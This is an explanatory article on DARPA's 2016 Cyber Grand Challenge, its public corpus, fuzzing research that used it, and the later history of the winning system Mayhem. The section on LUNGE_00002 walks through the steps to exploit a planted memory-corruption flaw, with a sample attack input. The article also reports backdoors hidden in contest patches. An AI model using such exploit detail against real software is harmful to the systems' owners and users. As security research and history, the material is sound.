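# The legacy of Mike Walker's Cyber Grand Challenge: its public data, the research built on it, Mayhem and the AI Cyber Challenge

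## The 2016 contest and the data DARPA released

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) was a contest between computer systems that found flaws in software, proved the flaws were real and repaired them, with no human help during play. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, announced it in October 2013, held a qualifier in June 2015 and staged the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Seven systems competed in the final, and the start-up ForAllSecure won the first prize of $2 million with a system named Mayhem. DARPA published the programs that the systems had attacked and defended, along with the systems' patches and attacks, and researchers later tested their tools on this material. From 2023 to 2025 the agency ran another contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that use large language models.

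### Mike Walker's aims

Mike Walker launched and led CGC as its program manager. He joined DARPA in January 2013, according to the biography attached to his 2015 talk *Machine vs. Machine*, after working in industry on red teams, which break into a client's systems to show where they are weak. He had also played capture the flag, a game in which teams attack each other's software while defending their own, and had written problems for it. He later became a senior director at Microsoft Research. His Microsoft biography gives the cost of CGC as $58 million.

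When DARPA (2013) announced the contest, Walker said it should do for information security what the agency's earlier races for driverless cars had done for driving. He said the time needed to answer a new attack might go "from zero-day to zero-second" (a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it). Pellerin (2016), writing for the Defense Department's news service, reported that, by Walker's account, intruders could use an unknown flaw for 312 days on average before anyone discovered it, and vendors then took a median of 24 days to patch it. Walker's long-term aim was to cut the whole process to minutes or seconds. He also wanted it to run without people, and in an early DARPA announcement he called fully automated systems the only effective approach to defense.

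He expected much less of the 2016 machines. According to the abstract of the 2015 talk, the first generation would not be able to compete meaningfully with expert analysts or defend working networks. Three weeks before the final, Walker said in DARPA's *Top Teams' Automated Cybersecurity Systems Preparing for Final Face-off* (2016) that it was still unknown whether autonomy of this kind "makes conceptual sense", and that a clear proof of concept would be revolutionary. On the day of the final, he said in DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) that the contest had given "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible".

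Walker told the audience in Las Vegas that the prototypes worked only on a very simple research operating system and used a huge amount of computing power on small example services, the Department of Defense reported. He said the bugs they found were less complex than real-world ones, and that such machines needed a great deal more engineering before they could guard a network in use. He compared them to Stanley, the car that won DARPA's 2005 race but could not have handled traffic.

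DARPA officials told Pellerin that all the software the machines wrote would stay on a public server permanently. Walker expected an "open-technology revolution" to benefit the military mainly through better commercial software.

### Fuzzing, symbolic execution and DECREE

DARPA called a competing machine's software a cyber reasoning system. These systems drew heavily on two techniques. One was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of inputs, most of them random alterations of earlier ones, and watching for crashes. Fuzzing is fast and requires little knowledge of the program, but it does badly at narrow checks. If a program continues only when four bytes of input equal one particular value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries.

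Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns, like x in algebra. The tool follows a path through the program, collects the condition that each branch imposes, and passes the conditions to a solver, which computes an input that meets all of them. The four-byte check becomes one equation. The difficulty is that each branch can double the number of paths, so thirty branches in a row can produce about a billion. Hybrid fuzzing combines the techniques, using symbolic execution where random mutation gets stuck.

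Both techniques are older than the contest. Shellphish, the third-place team, wrote in the hacker magazine Phrack (2017) that analysts had used such tools only to augment their own abilities, and that the goal of CGC was to remove the hackers from the process.

All the contest programs ran on DECREE, the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment, a stripped-down operating system based on Linux. Programs use system calls to request services from an operating system. Linux has several hundred of these, and DECREE has seven. They end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, allocate memory, free memory and obtain random bytes, according to a copy of DARPA's documentation hosted by Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group that then ran the human contest at the DEF CON hacker convention. A DECREE program cannot open a file. Having only seven calls to model made it easier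 to build analysis tools. According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is DECREE?* (2016), a program given the same starting conditions and input should execute the same instructions and touch the same memory every time. The organizers could therefore rerun a round and expect the same scores. DECREE also had its own file format, so an attack written for the contest was of no use against ordinary computers.

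### What the corpus holds for one program

The CGC corpus, the public archive of this material, has much the same parts for each program. An example is LUNGE_00002, one of the first two samples that competitors received before the qualifier. Lunge Technology, a company that wrote some of the programs and later curated the corpus, describes it in *Overview of released samples* as a recreation of MS08-067, the Windows flaw that the Conficker worm exploited.

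The program is a network service for looking up sections of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules. Users move between sections by typing paths, in which `|` separates the parts and `++` means "go up one level". The service shortens each path before using it, so that `|foo|++|` becomes `|`. To do this it finds the `++|`, searches backwards for the start of the previous part, and writes the rest of the path there. The search doesn't stop at the beginning of the input, so if the right `|` is missing, it continues into the memory before the path, and the service writes the user's text at the next `|` it finds.

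Lunge Technology's *Qualifying Event Style Sample Challenge* describes the steps needed to turn this into an attack. A count of the service's sections is stored just before the path in memory. At first its value equals the code for `|`, so the search ends there harmlessly. The attacker has to change the count by adding a section with the command `put`, which works only after `ch_sec |` has set a current section. That earlier command also leaves a `|` further back for the search to find. An input such as `ch_sec |A|++|++|AAAAAAAAAA|` then goes up one level too many. By repeating the command, the attacker can overwrite a function pointer, the stored address of code that the service will later run. A fuzzer that alters inputs at random is unlikely to produce these commands in the right order.

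For each program, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* provides the C or C++ source code, the compiled binary and a description that identifies the flaws by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaw types. It also provides the author's proof of vulnerability for each planted flaw, which is an input or program that demonstrates the flaw. For the final, the programs' authors also estimated how hard each flaw would be to find, prove and fix.

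The remaining part is a set of functionality tests. In *House Rules*, their account of designing the scoring, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. A patch is useful only if the program still works. Each program's author therefore supplied a generator that could produce thousands of different exchanges with the program, along with the logic for checking the replies. With the proofs and the tests, a researcher can check whether a patch stops the known attacks and whether it has broken anything else.

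The programs are small. In *Cyber Grand Challenge by DARPA*, the blogger kevinkoo001 (2016) counted roughly 400,000 lines of code, including headers, in the 131 qualifier programs, or about 3,000 lines each. The flaws are also synthetic, planted by contest authors, although many follow real cases, as LUNGE_00002 does.

### Rules and scoring

Of 104 registered teams, 28 reached the qualifier on June 3, 2015, according to DARPA (2015). Their machines received 131 unfamiliar binaries and had 24 hours to return a patched version of each, with a proof of vulnerability if they could find one. At this stage, an input that crashed the program counted as proof. Walker told Pellerin that the machines proved at least one security-critical flaw in 73 percent of the programs. Together, the machines fixed all 590 flaws that the organizers knew of, though no single team came close to fixing them all.

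The final was a live game in which the seven machines played 96 rounds of roughly five minutes each over about nine hours. The game used 82 programs, which were added and removed on a fixed schedule, usually with 15 in play at once. Each machine defended its own copy of every program and attacked its six rivals' copies.

A crash no longer counted as proof. An attacking machine had to demonstrate either register control or a memory leak. For register control, it had to make the program crash with the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and one other processor register set to values the referee had just assigned. This stood in for an attack that runs the intruder's code. In a trace from round 20 that Lunge Technology preserved, ForAllSecure's machine does this to a program defended by the University of Idaho team, putting the assigned value 0xaabec6a3 into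 the register ebx. For a memory leak, an attacker had to report four consecutive bytes from a page of random data inside the program. This stood in for the theft of a secret such as a password.

Machines could also inspect each other's defenses, because rivals received a copy of each patch one round before it took effect. The program being patched counted as offline for that round. DARPA wanted defenses that would hold up without secrecy, and it wanted downtime to carry a penalty, as it does in business. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. But some teams planted back doors in their patches to punish anyone who copied them, and one included a decoy flaw that several opponents wasted attacks on.

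The score for one program in one round was 100 × availability × security × evaluation, with a maximum of 400. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the program failed tests, slowed down or used more memory. Security was 2 if every rival attack failed and 1 if any succeeded. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals against which the machine's attack worked.

Suppose a machine's patch slows a program enough to reduce availability to 0.9. No rival breaks the patched program, so security is 2. The machine's proof succeeds against three of the six rivals, so evaluation is 1 + 3/6 = 1.5. The score is 100 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 270. Other situations score as follows.

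| Situation in one round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program left alone, no successful attack | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Original program left alone, a rival succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Program offline while a patch waits | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Slightly slow patch holds, own proof beats three rivals | 0.9 | 2 | 1.5 | 270 |
| Perfect patch holds, own proof beats all six | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |

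These numbers made patching risky. If rivals were breaking a program every round, a team that patched it perfectly lost 100 points in the offline round but gained 100 more in each round after it, so it soon recovered the loss. If nobody was attacking successfully, the same patch lost the team 200 points. Competitors proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs, and Price and colleagues concluded that a machine would have scored higher by patching only after a successful attack.

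The blogger fuzyll (2016) used the released scores to estimate that a machine that did nothing would have earned 258,500 points, behind Mayhem's 270,042 and the runner-up's 262,036 but ahead of the actual third place, at 254,452. The estimate may be too high, as fuzyll acknowledged, because some attacks that failed against patched rivals might have worked against an unpatched program. Each such attack would have lowered the idle machine's score by 100 points, and 41 of them would have dropped it below third place. A flawless machine would have scored 568,800, so Mayhem earned less than half of the available points, which fits Walker's modest forecast better than his talk of revolution.

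### How the data came out

DARPA released the material in stages, starting with source code for sample programs in 2014. Shortly after the 2015 qualifier, it published details of the 131 programs and the top 13 teams' submissions.

The release date of the final's data is less clear. On August 8, 2016, kevinkoo001 noted that a file archive of the final was available. But in April 2017, Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits wrote on the Dailydave mailing list that DARPA had not released the raw data. Manouchehri (2017) replied that it had come out a few months earlier and contained about 20,000 patched binaries. The submissions were public by February 19, 2017 at the latest, since fuzyll's analysis of the same files has an update with that date.

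The data were hard to use. The archive of patches, network filters, scores and hardware logs filled 37 gigabytes when unpacked, and Eagle (2017), who helped design the scoring, knew of no official document describing how the submissions file was organized. Stortz (2017) complained that DARPA had left out both the kernel, or operating-system core, used in the final and the code that measured the scores. Another user on the list, Manouchehri, found that each program had a PDF file attached to it. Price and colleagues explained that the organizers had added the PDFs as padding because the programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could ruin a patch's score. Teams learned to strip out the padding and use the space for general-purpose defenses. The machines' patches therefore contain much generic hardening alongside the targeted repairs.

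On April 24, 2017, Nighswander (2017) told the list that a more convenient version, a browsable corpus, had just appeared. Its named author is Brian Caswell of Lunge Technology. It covers 250 programs and adds scores, graphs and traces of individual attacks. The collection is now at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff helped design the scoring, and is free to use for research or for running a similar event. The laboratory's archive also includes virtual machines and source code for the tools from both the qualifier and the final.

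### The Trail of Bits port

DECREE simplified the contest but kept most researchers from using the programs. Analysis tools for Linux, Windows or macOS could not read its file format, and anyone trying the programs had to install a special operating system first. In August 2016 Trail of Bits published cb-multios, a version that runs on all three ordinary systems. Two interns did the porting. They compiled the programs without the standard header files, replaced the seven DECREE calls with native equivalents and made minor fixes for different compilers, according to Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?*

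Trail of Bits hoped that the programs would become a standard benchmark, and pointed to the rapid progress in machine learning once that field had shared tests. Earlier test collections consisted mostly of snippets of faulty code, whereas these were whole programs, including games and image processors, with working tests and known flaws. The company also had "very high confidence" that all the bugs in them had been found, so that users could check a tool's results against a complete list. The final gave some reason to doubt this, because Eagle reported, in the message that Stortz answered, that machines had found unintended flaws in at least five of the 20 programs they broke. A bug that a tool reports may be real even if it is missing from the list.

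The port also covers only the programs, which came with source code. The competing machines' patches exist as DECREE binaries, which still run only on DECREE or an emulator for it.

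## How researchers used the challenge programs

On April 20, 2017, eight months after the final, Dave Aitel, founder of the security company Immunity, asked the Dailydave mailing list three questions, which Manouchehri (2017) quoted in a reply, *DARPA CGC Recap*. The first was whether Mayhem could find any bugs that the open-source tools of Shellphish and Trail of Bits could not, or whether the final score was "essentially noise". The second was whether adding a constraint solver to a fuzzer made it 10 percent better or 1 percent, and whether building a few special cases into the fuzzer would be better. The third was which bugs nobody could find, and why.

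Researchers could run a fuzzer on the challenge programs with and without symbolic execution, then compare how many programs crashed to measure how much symbolic execution helped.

### Hybrid fuzzing in Driller

Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016), at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published the first such figures in *Driller* that February, before the final. The paper presents a hybrid fuzzer of the same name, which Shellphish used in its contest machine. Driller combines American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a popular fuzzer that keeps any input that reaches a new part of the program and mutates it further, with angr, a symbolic execution engine.

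Driller rests on a distinction between general input, such as a user's name, which can take many values, and specific input, such as the name of a command, which has to match one of a few. Checks on specific input divide a program into compartments. A fuzzer explores the inside of a compartment quickly, and a solver can compute the value that opens the next one. The two parts take turns:

1. AFL mutates inputs until a set number of attempts has turned up no new transition between blocks of code. Driller then treats it as stuck.
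2. Driller passes the inputs that AFL kept to angr, which retraces the path each one takes. Every input byte stays fixed at its actual value, so there is only one path to follow and the number of paths cannot explode.
3. At each branch, angr checks whether the other side would lead to a transition that AFL has never reached. If so, it briefly lifts the fixed values and has the solver compute an input that goes there.
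4. AFL takes the new inputs and mutates them in turn. The cycle repeats until the program crashes or time runs out.

One qualifier program, NRFIN_00017, builds a model of an electrical circuit from a design that the user sends. It first reads a 32-bit number and continues only if the number is 13980 or 809110. AFL reached 58 blocks of code before getting stuck at this check. The solver supplied both numbers, but AFL soon got stuck at another check. A second round of solving let it reach 271 more blocks. A third round produced the codes for particular circuit breakers and let AFL reach another 74 blocks, where it found an input that crashed the program. The process took about two and a quarter hours.

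Stephens and colleagues ran Driller on 126 of the 131 qualifier programs, for up to 24 hours each. They left out the other five because each consisted of several binaries that communicate with one another. Fuzzing alone, with four processor cores per program, crashed 68, and symbolic execution alone crashed 16. Driller, which had the same four cores for fuzzing plus a shared pool of 64 for angr, crashed 77.

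Driller crashed nine more programs than fuzzing alone, an increase of 13 percent. (The paper gives 12 percent, which is nine divided by Driller's total of 77.) Symbolic execution alone had crashed three of the nine, so only the combination crashed the other six. AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and the solver produced useful inputs for 13 of them. The gain came from those 13, a small part of the collection. In them, AFL's first attempt accounted for only 28 percent of the code transitions that Driller eventually reached, and AFL found another 57 percent by mutating inputs from the solver.

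Driller's count of 77 matched that of the top-scoring team in the qualifier and was well above every other team's. Stephens and colleagues called the comparison only indicative, because they had been free to refine Driller while the team had worked under strict time limits.

### Ten percent or one percent

Fuzzing is random, so a difference of a few programs may be due to chance. In 2019 the developers of DigFuzz, another hybrid fuzzer, reran Driller on 118 of the same programs, with three 12-hour runs per program. Every tool had two copies of AFL per program, and the hybrid tools had one more process for symbolic execution.

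| Tool | Programs crashed in at least one run | In at least two runs | In all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL alone | 73 | 70 | 68 |
| Driller | 75 | 71 | 67 |
| Hybrid that picks inputs for the solver at random | 77 | 73 | 68 |
| DigFuzz | 81 | 77 | 73 |

Driller's lead over AFL shrank to at most two programs, about 3 percent, and Driller was one program behind when only programs crashed in every run were counted. DigFuzz beat AFL by 7 to 11 percent. Both of Aitel's figures were therefore roughly right, depending on how the tool used its solver.

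Driller runs its solver only when AFL stops finding new paths, but a fuzzer can keep finding unimportant paths while failing the one check that guards a bug. DigFuzz runs its solver from the start and gives it the paths the fuzzer is least likely to take. It estimates each path's probability from the inputs the fuzzer has already tried. If half of them pass one check and none of 3,000 passes the next, DigFuzz assigns the second check a probability of 3/3,000, so the path's probability is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. On the challenge program NRFIN_00017, AFL alone found no crash in 12 hours. Driller took 2,590 seconds to get past the last check, and DigFuzz took 691.

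Aitel's suggestion of special cases worked well on some programs and less well on others. A simple version gives the fuzzer a dictionary of the constants that appear in the program, so that it can insert 13980 whole instead of guessing it. The T-Fuzz paper tested AFL with such a dictionary in 2018 on 296 contest binaries. With one core per binary, AFL crashed 105 in 24 hours. Driller, with two cores, crashed 121, so the dictionary did not make Driller's solver redundant.

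LAVA-M is a set of four Unix utilities into which a tool automatically inserted bugs, typically behind a comparison with a four-byte constant. In the DigFuzz tests, AFL with a dictionary found nearly as many bugs as DigFuzz in three of the utilities. AFL found a total of two bugs in those three without a dictionary and 134 with one, while DigFuzz found 135 with a dictionary. In the fourth utility, `who`, DigFuzz kept a clear lead, with 167 bugs to AFL's 125.

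T-Fuzz instead changes the program. When AFL gets stuck, T-Fuzz reverses the check that blocks it and fuzzes the altered version. It then uses symbolic execution to work out whether an input could cause the same crash in the original. T-Fuzz crashed 166 of the 296 binaries using half as many cores as Driller, but missed 10 that Driller crashed.

T-Fuzz did best against checksums, which are values that a program calculates from the rest of the input to detect errors. CROMU_00030, a game played over a simulated wireless protocol, has ten rounds of checks, each with a checksum. Driller's solver could not produce a valid message. T-Fuzz reached the flaw in about four hours, but its verification step rejected the crash as a false alarm, and the developers had to confirm by hand that the crash was real.

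Checksums explain only some of the bugs that nobody could find, since T-Fuzz and Driller together still failed to crash 120 of the 296 binaries. None of these tests included Mayhem, the winner, so they don't show whether it could find anything that the public tools could not.

### Why the counts differ

Papers that all claim to use "the CGC programs" often use different sets of them.

*Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) used 150 of the 200 programs in the Trail of Bits port, choosing those that read from standard input. It trained a fuzzer that learns from experience on 75 of them and tested it on the other 75. *Improving Grey-Box Fuzzing by Modeling Program Behavior* (2018) also used the port, but only 24 randomly chosen programs because time was limited.

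| Count | What it includes | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| 131 | All programs from the 2015 qualifier | |
| 126 | The same, without five that consist of several binaries | Driller |
| 118 | The same, without eight more on which AFL did not work | DigFuzz |
| 200 | Programs in the port | |
| 150 | Ported programs that read from standard input | *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* |
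| 248 | Challenges in the full release | |
| 296 | Binaries in those 248 challenges | T-Fuzz |

The choice of programs affects the results. AFL crashed 54 percent of the programs in the Driller test, 62 percent in at least one run of the DigFuzz test, and 35 percent in the T-Fuzz test. Hardware and time limits also varied, so only comparisons within one paper mean much.

### Mechanical Phish and angr

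Shellphish published the source code of its contest machine, Mechanical Phish, after the final, so researchers could study a complete system that found flaws, wrote attacks and produced patches. Within about six months, *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) reviewed Mechanical Phish's methods alongside Mayhem's.

Other researchers used angr more than any other component in the tests above. It was public before the final, and DigFuzz and T-Fuzz both depend on it. Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues explained why they built it in *(State of) The Art of War* (2016). Many techniques for analyzing binaries existed only as research prototypes that nobody else could obtain, so each new group had to rebuild earlier work first. When researchers compared two techniques, they often used unrelated implementations on different programs, so they could not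 tell whether the better result came from the technique or its implementation.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues rebuilt a range of published techniques on one engine and evaluated them on the contest programs. These included techniques for finding flaws, replaying crashes, generating exploits and adapting exploits to get past defenses. The programs suited this work because DECREE was easy to model and because the flaws, the attacks and the qualifying teams' results were public. They also varied from 4 kilobytes to 10 megabytes in size and from simple echo servers to image-processing libraries.

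One of angr's basic tasks is to map a program's control flow, meaning which blocks of code can follow which. Rewriting, patching and many forms of bug finding start from this map, but a compiled program doesn't contain it. The tool disassembles a block, finds its possible exits, and repeats the process for each block they lead to. Indirect jumps are hard to resolve because their destinations depend on values the program computes as it runs. If the tool misses one destination, it may also miss all the code beyond it.

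### Uses outside bug finding

The functionality tests made the programs useful to people with little interest in the planted flaws. GrammaTech, a software-analysis company that was part of the runner-up team, maintains its own version of the collection. The company has built the programs for 32-bit and 64-bit Intel processors and for ARM, the processor family used in most phones. Its version includes DARPA's tools for sending test inputs to each program and checking the output.

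In the company's instructions, the prepared tests go in a directory named "rewriting". Binary rewriting means changing a compiled program without its source code, for example to add a protection against attack. Anyone who does this has to show that the program still works, and the contest's tests can be used to check this. The instructions cover the set-up but include no results.

In *Analyzing Software*, Ifquat and Kish, two students at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, changed how the programs are built. Their version lets a researcher compile a program with a chosen flaw present or absent. They wanted to test analysis tools on one flaw at a time and to provide training data for machine learning. They found that the collection of programs was not standardized enough for easy analysis, and they documented the flaws of two programs in detail.

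### The corpus as a benchmark

By 2018, the contest programs and LAVA-M were the popular test suites with artificial bugs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) counted four fuzzers evaluated on the contest programs and five on LAVA-M within two years.

Their own experiments showed why it matters to test on programs whose flaws are known. They fuzzed cxxfilt, a small programming utility, and obtained 57,044 crashing inputs that AFL's usual measure treated as distinct. When they traced the crashes to the changes that fixed them, they found nine bugs. Another common method, grouping crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them, still gave 595 groups. A researcher who counts crashes in ordinary software can therefore overstate the number of bugs by a factor of dozens or thousands, depending on the method.

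Klees and colleagues nevertheless doubted that success on the contest programs would carry over to real ones. The qualifier programs averaged 1,774 lines of code (kevinkoo001's higher count included headers), and many used simple text protocols like those of telnet, an old remote-login system. They knew of no independent study of how realistic the programs were. They also warned that developers who test on a fixed set may add tricks that work only on that set. They proposed a test suite that would change in part at regular intervals, perhaps through a recurring competition.

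The challenge programs' operating system, DECREE, made the results harder to generalize. When DigFuzz's developers tried it on more than 20 real-world programs, angr got through less than 10 percent of the branches on an average path before it reached a system call it did not support. They left the evaluation on real software for later. Trail of Bits had pointed out in 2016 that the contestants had spent years adapting their tools to DECREE's peculiarities. The Driller and DigFuzz results are good evidence of how two ways of using a solver perform on small programs, but they do little to show that either tool would help maintainers of larger software such as a web browser.

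*A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) made a narrower criticism that bears on Aitel's question about the bugs nobody could find. It objected that neither the contest programs nor LAVA-M shows which program features stop a fuzzer. A researcher can see that a tool failed on a program, but has to investigate by hand to learn whether a checksum, a constant or something else stopped it.

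In *Magma* (2020), Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer built an alternative from real software. They took seven widely used open-source programs and libraries, about two million lines of code in total, and put back 118 bugs that the maintainers had fixed. The average Magma target is about 160 times as long as the average qualifier program. They also added a small check at each bug that records when a fuzzer reaches the faulty code and when it triggers the fault.

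The contest programs have no such check, and researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. Klees and colleagues wrote that a telltale sign shows which bug a fuzzer has triggered. Hazimeh and colleagues wrote that the corpus has an example attack for every known flaw but nothing that connects a new crash to its cause. Researchers who used the programs in 2025 had to inspect the crashes by hand, which supports the view of Hazimeh and colleagues.

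The argument for using the contest programs was that the alternatives also had faults. Ordinary software comes without a full list of its bugs. LAVA-M has a complete list, but all its bugs are of one simple type. In *Magma*, Hazimeh and colleagues counted an average of 566 bugs per program in LAVA-M, against 4.5 in the qualifier set, and acknowledged that the contest programs had the wider variety. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) considered LAVA-M, Google's fuzzing suite, Magma (which then covered only six programs) and the contest programs for a comparison of fuzzers. It chose the contest programs, citing the diversity of their bugs and their similarity to those in real software.

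The case for using the corpus was stronger in research on patches than in fuzzing, because the corpus includes functionality tests, which researchers need to check a repair but not to benchmark a fuzzer.

### Recent use

Researchers still used the programs in 2025, mainly as a supplement. In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) compared 13 fuzzers with five static analyzers, which look for bugs in source code without running it. They needed programs that a fuzzer could run, with bugs of a known type and location, and they did not want a set that one kind of tool had produced. Only Magma and the contest programs met these criteria, and the researchers considered the contest programs less realistic.

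Hassler and colleagues therefore relied on Magma for most of the study. They ran only one fuzzer, AFL++, a successor of AFL, on the contest programs because the crashes required manual work. Flawfinder, one of the static analyzers, did poorly on the contest programs because it searches for risky functions from the standard C library, such as `strcpy`, which the programs rarely call.

Their results on Magma update the answer to Aitel's question about solvers. One of the 13 fuzzers was SymCC-AFL, a hybrid that speeds up symbolic execution by compiling it into the program. On Magma's real bugs, it and other sophisticated fuzzers often did worse than simpler ones. The best fuzzer, AFL++, found 37 of the 112 bugs in the current version of the benchmark. DigFuzz's gain of around 10 percent on the contest programs therefore did not generally extend to hybrid fuzzers on larger software.

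Other recent papers cite the contest as history. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, repeats Driller's counts of 77, 68 and 16 and credits it with "some improvements" over AFL. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software built into devices, lists the contest among earlier benchmarks. It uses real programs and bugs instead, and notes that researchers still debate how representative synthetic ones are.

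The corpus has another weakness as a test for language models. Its source code, flaw descriptions, working attacks and patches have been public for years, so a model may have trained on them and could score well through recall instead of analysis. A fuzzer has no store of published solutions, although its designers may have tuned it to the corpus. The build options that Ifquat and Kish added suggest a way to check for recall. A tester could remove a documented flaw from a program and ask the model to examine the program. If the model still reported the flaw, it would probably be repeating the published description.

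## What became of Mayhem, the winning system

Before the contest, David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, built Mayhem with his students as a research tool for finding flaws in compiled programs without their source code. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues presented it in 2012 in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*. For every bug it reported, Mayhem produced a working exploit that opened a shell, a command prompt from which an intruder can run other programs. That same year, Brumley founded ForAllSecure with Thanassis Avgerinos and Alexandre Rebert, two of the students who had worked on the paper. According to ForAllSecure, the university owns four US patents on the founders' work and has licensed them exclusively to the company.

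The researchers also tried Mayhem on ordinary software. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a run on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs, at an average of 28 cents each in rented computing, and produced 250 exploits that opened a shell.

### How the contest machine worked

For CGC, the team turned this tool into a system that could also patch programs and decide when to use a patch. DARPA funded two years of work.

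The team told Defense One (2016) that it looked for flaws by running Mayhem's symbolic execution engine alongside a fuzzer called Murphy. By Brumley's count, fuzzing found 67 percent of the bugs Mayhem found in the contest, and symbolic execution found 33 percent. He added that the engine often reached a promising part of a program and handed it to the fuzzer, which then found the bug, so the split understates symbolic execution's contribution.

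Patching was new to the team. Mayhem made two kinds of patch, both by rewriting the compiled program. One kind added general protections, such as checks that catch an overwritten return address, whether or not anyone had found a flaw. The other added a safety check where Mayhem had found a bug. Mayhem also generated regression tests, which show whether a change has broken anything, and ran them on every candidate patch. The target was a slowdown of less than 5 percent with no loss of function. Brumley thought this testing was one reason his team won.

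The contest's scoring penalized needless patches, so Mayhem held a patch back until an attack seemed likely. Rebert, who led the team, explained the method in an episode of Vamosi's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, which ForAllSecure produces. If Mayhem found a bug within seconds, it patched the program, because rivals would probably find the bug too. The referee's reports of crashes were another warning sign. The team also tried to provoke needless patches from its rivals. When Mayhem could crash a program but not exploit it, it sent the crashing input anyway, because a rival that patched the program in response would lose a round's points.

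The team had planned to hide an attack in Mayhem's patches that would take over any rival machine that ran them in QEMU, a common emulator. DARPA clarified that the rules forbade this, and the team removed the attack on the last day before the final, Brumley said in *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151*, ForAllSecure's transcript of a June 2019 interview.

### The stall in the final

Mayhem won although it stopped working properly more than halfway through the contest. Team members noticed that it had stopped sending network traffic and asked DARPA to let them restart it. Walker refused, because neither DARPA's hardware nor its software had failed and the rules allowed no human help. The team never established the cause. Mayhem was submitting work for rounds that were already over, so the team suspected that data had arrived faster than the machine could process it.

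Mayhem kept most of its lead despite the stall, which lasted for about the last 30 rounds, according to fuzyll. The scores fuzyll extracted for those rounds total 80,467 points for Mayhem and 82,207 for the runner-up, Xandra, so Mayhem's lead shrank by only 1,740 points, from 9,746 to 8,006. Rebert attributed this to rivals landing few attacks by then, which made leaving the programs alone close to the best strategy.

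### Against human teams

The organizers of the human contest at DEF CON invited Mayhem to play in it, starting the day after the final. Walker said in the announcement by DARPA (2016) that it "would be shocking" if Mayhem finished anywhere but last.

Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate's (2016) corrected scores. The team above it had 73,368. The winner, PPP, had 113,555. PPP was a Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley advised, and it shared members with ForAllSecure. By Brumley's account, Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. The organizers also noted that it had pulled ahead many times.

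The result is a poor measure of the gap between machine and human. The organizers had adapted their game to the CGC format, but their records of network traffic had the sender and receiver reversed. Human players swapped them back, but Mayhem could not interpret the data. Rebert told Vamosi in the next episode that he spent a night fixing the problem, after which Mayhem found a few more crashes. The programs were also much harder than CGC's. A member of both teams recalled a dozen or fewer, all very difficult, whereas CGC's had ranged from easy to slightly hard.

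On one occasion, Mayhem surprised the winning team, PPP, by exploiting a flaw that PPP's players had found but thought would be tedious to exploit. The flaw let an attacker write a single zero byte where it didn't belong. Mayhem used the byte to alter a stored address, which made the program restore the wrong values to its variables and gave Mayhem another way to attack it. PPP and other teams also copied some of Mayhem's patches, since they trusted a machine not to have planted a back door.

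### Contracts, funding and sale

Just after the win, Rebert told reporters that the company was largely self-funded and would spend the prize on operations and research, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Protecting the World's Software*, Brumley spoke of soon bringing the technology to consumers to protect devices such as smartphones. The company was then unsure what to do for about eight months. Brumley said in the 2019 interview that DARPA's role was to show that something was possible, not to carry it further.

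ForAllSecure entered the market in 2017 through a contract with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. China and Israel had also offered contracts, according to Simonite's *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon*. As a trial, the company had to look for flaws in the control software of a passenger plane that US forces also fly in a military version. Mayhem found one within minutes, and the manufacturer confirmed and fixed it. ForAllSecure said the 2017 contract was worth millions of dollars and had let it grow without giving up shares. It launched its first commercial product in 2019.

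A larger contract followed on April 23, 2020. Eversden (2020), in *DIU awards $45M contract for weapon systems cybersecurity*, reported that it ran for five years and that its users were two Air Force cyber units, the Naval Sea Systems Command and an Army research center for communications and intelligence systems. All of them had tested prototypes of Mayhem. Headlines gave the value as $45 million, but ForAllSecure (2020) wrote "up to" that sum in its press release and Brumley called it a ceiling, so the figure doesn't show what the company earned.

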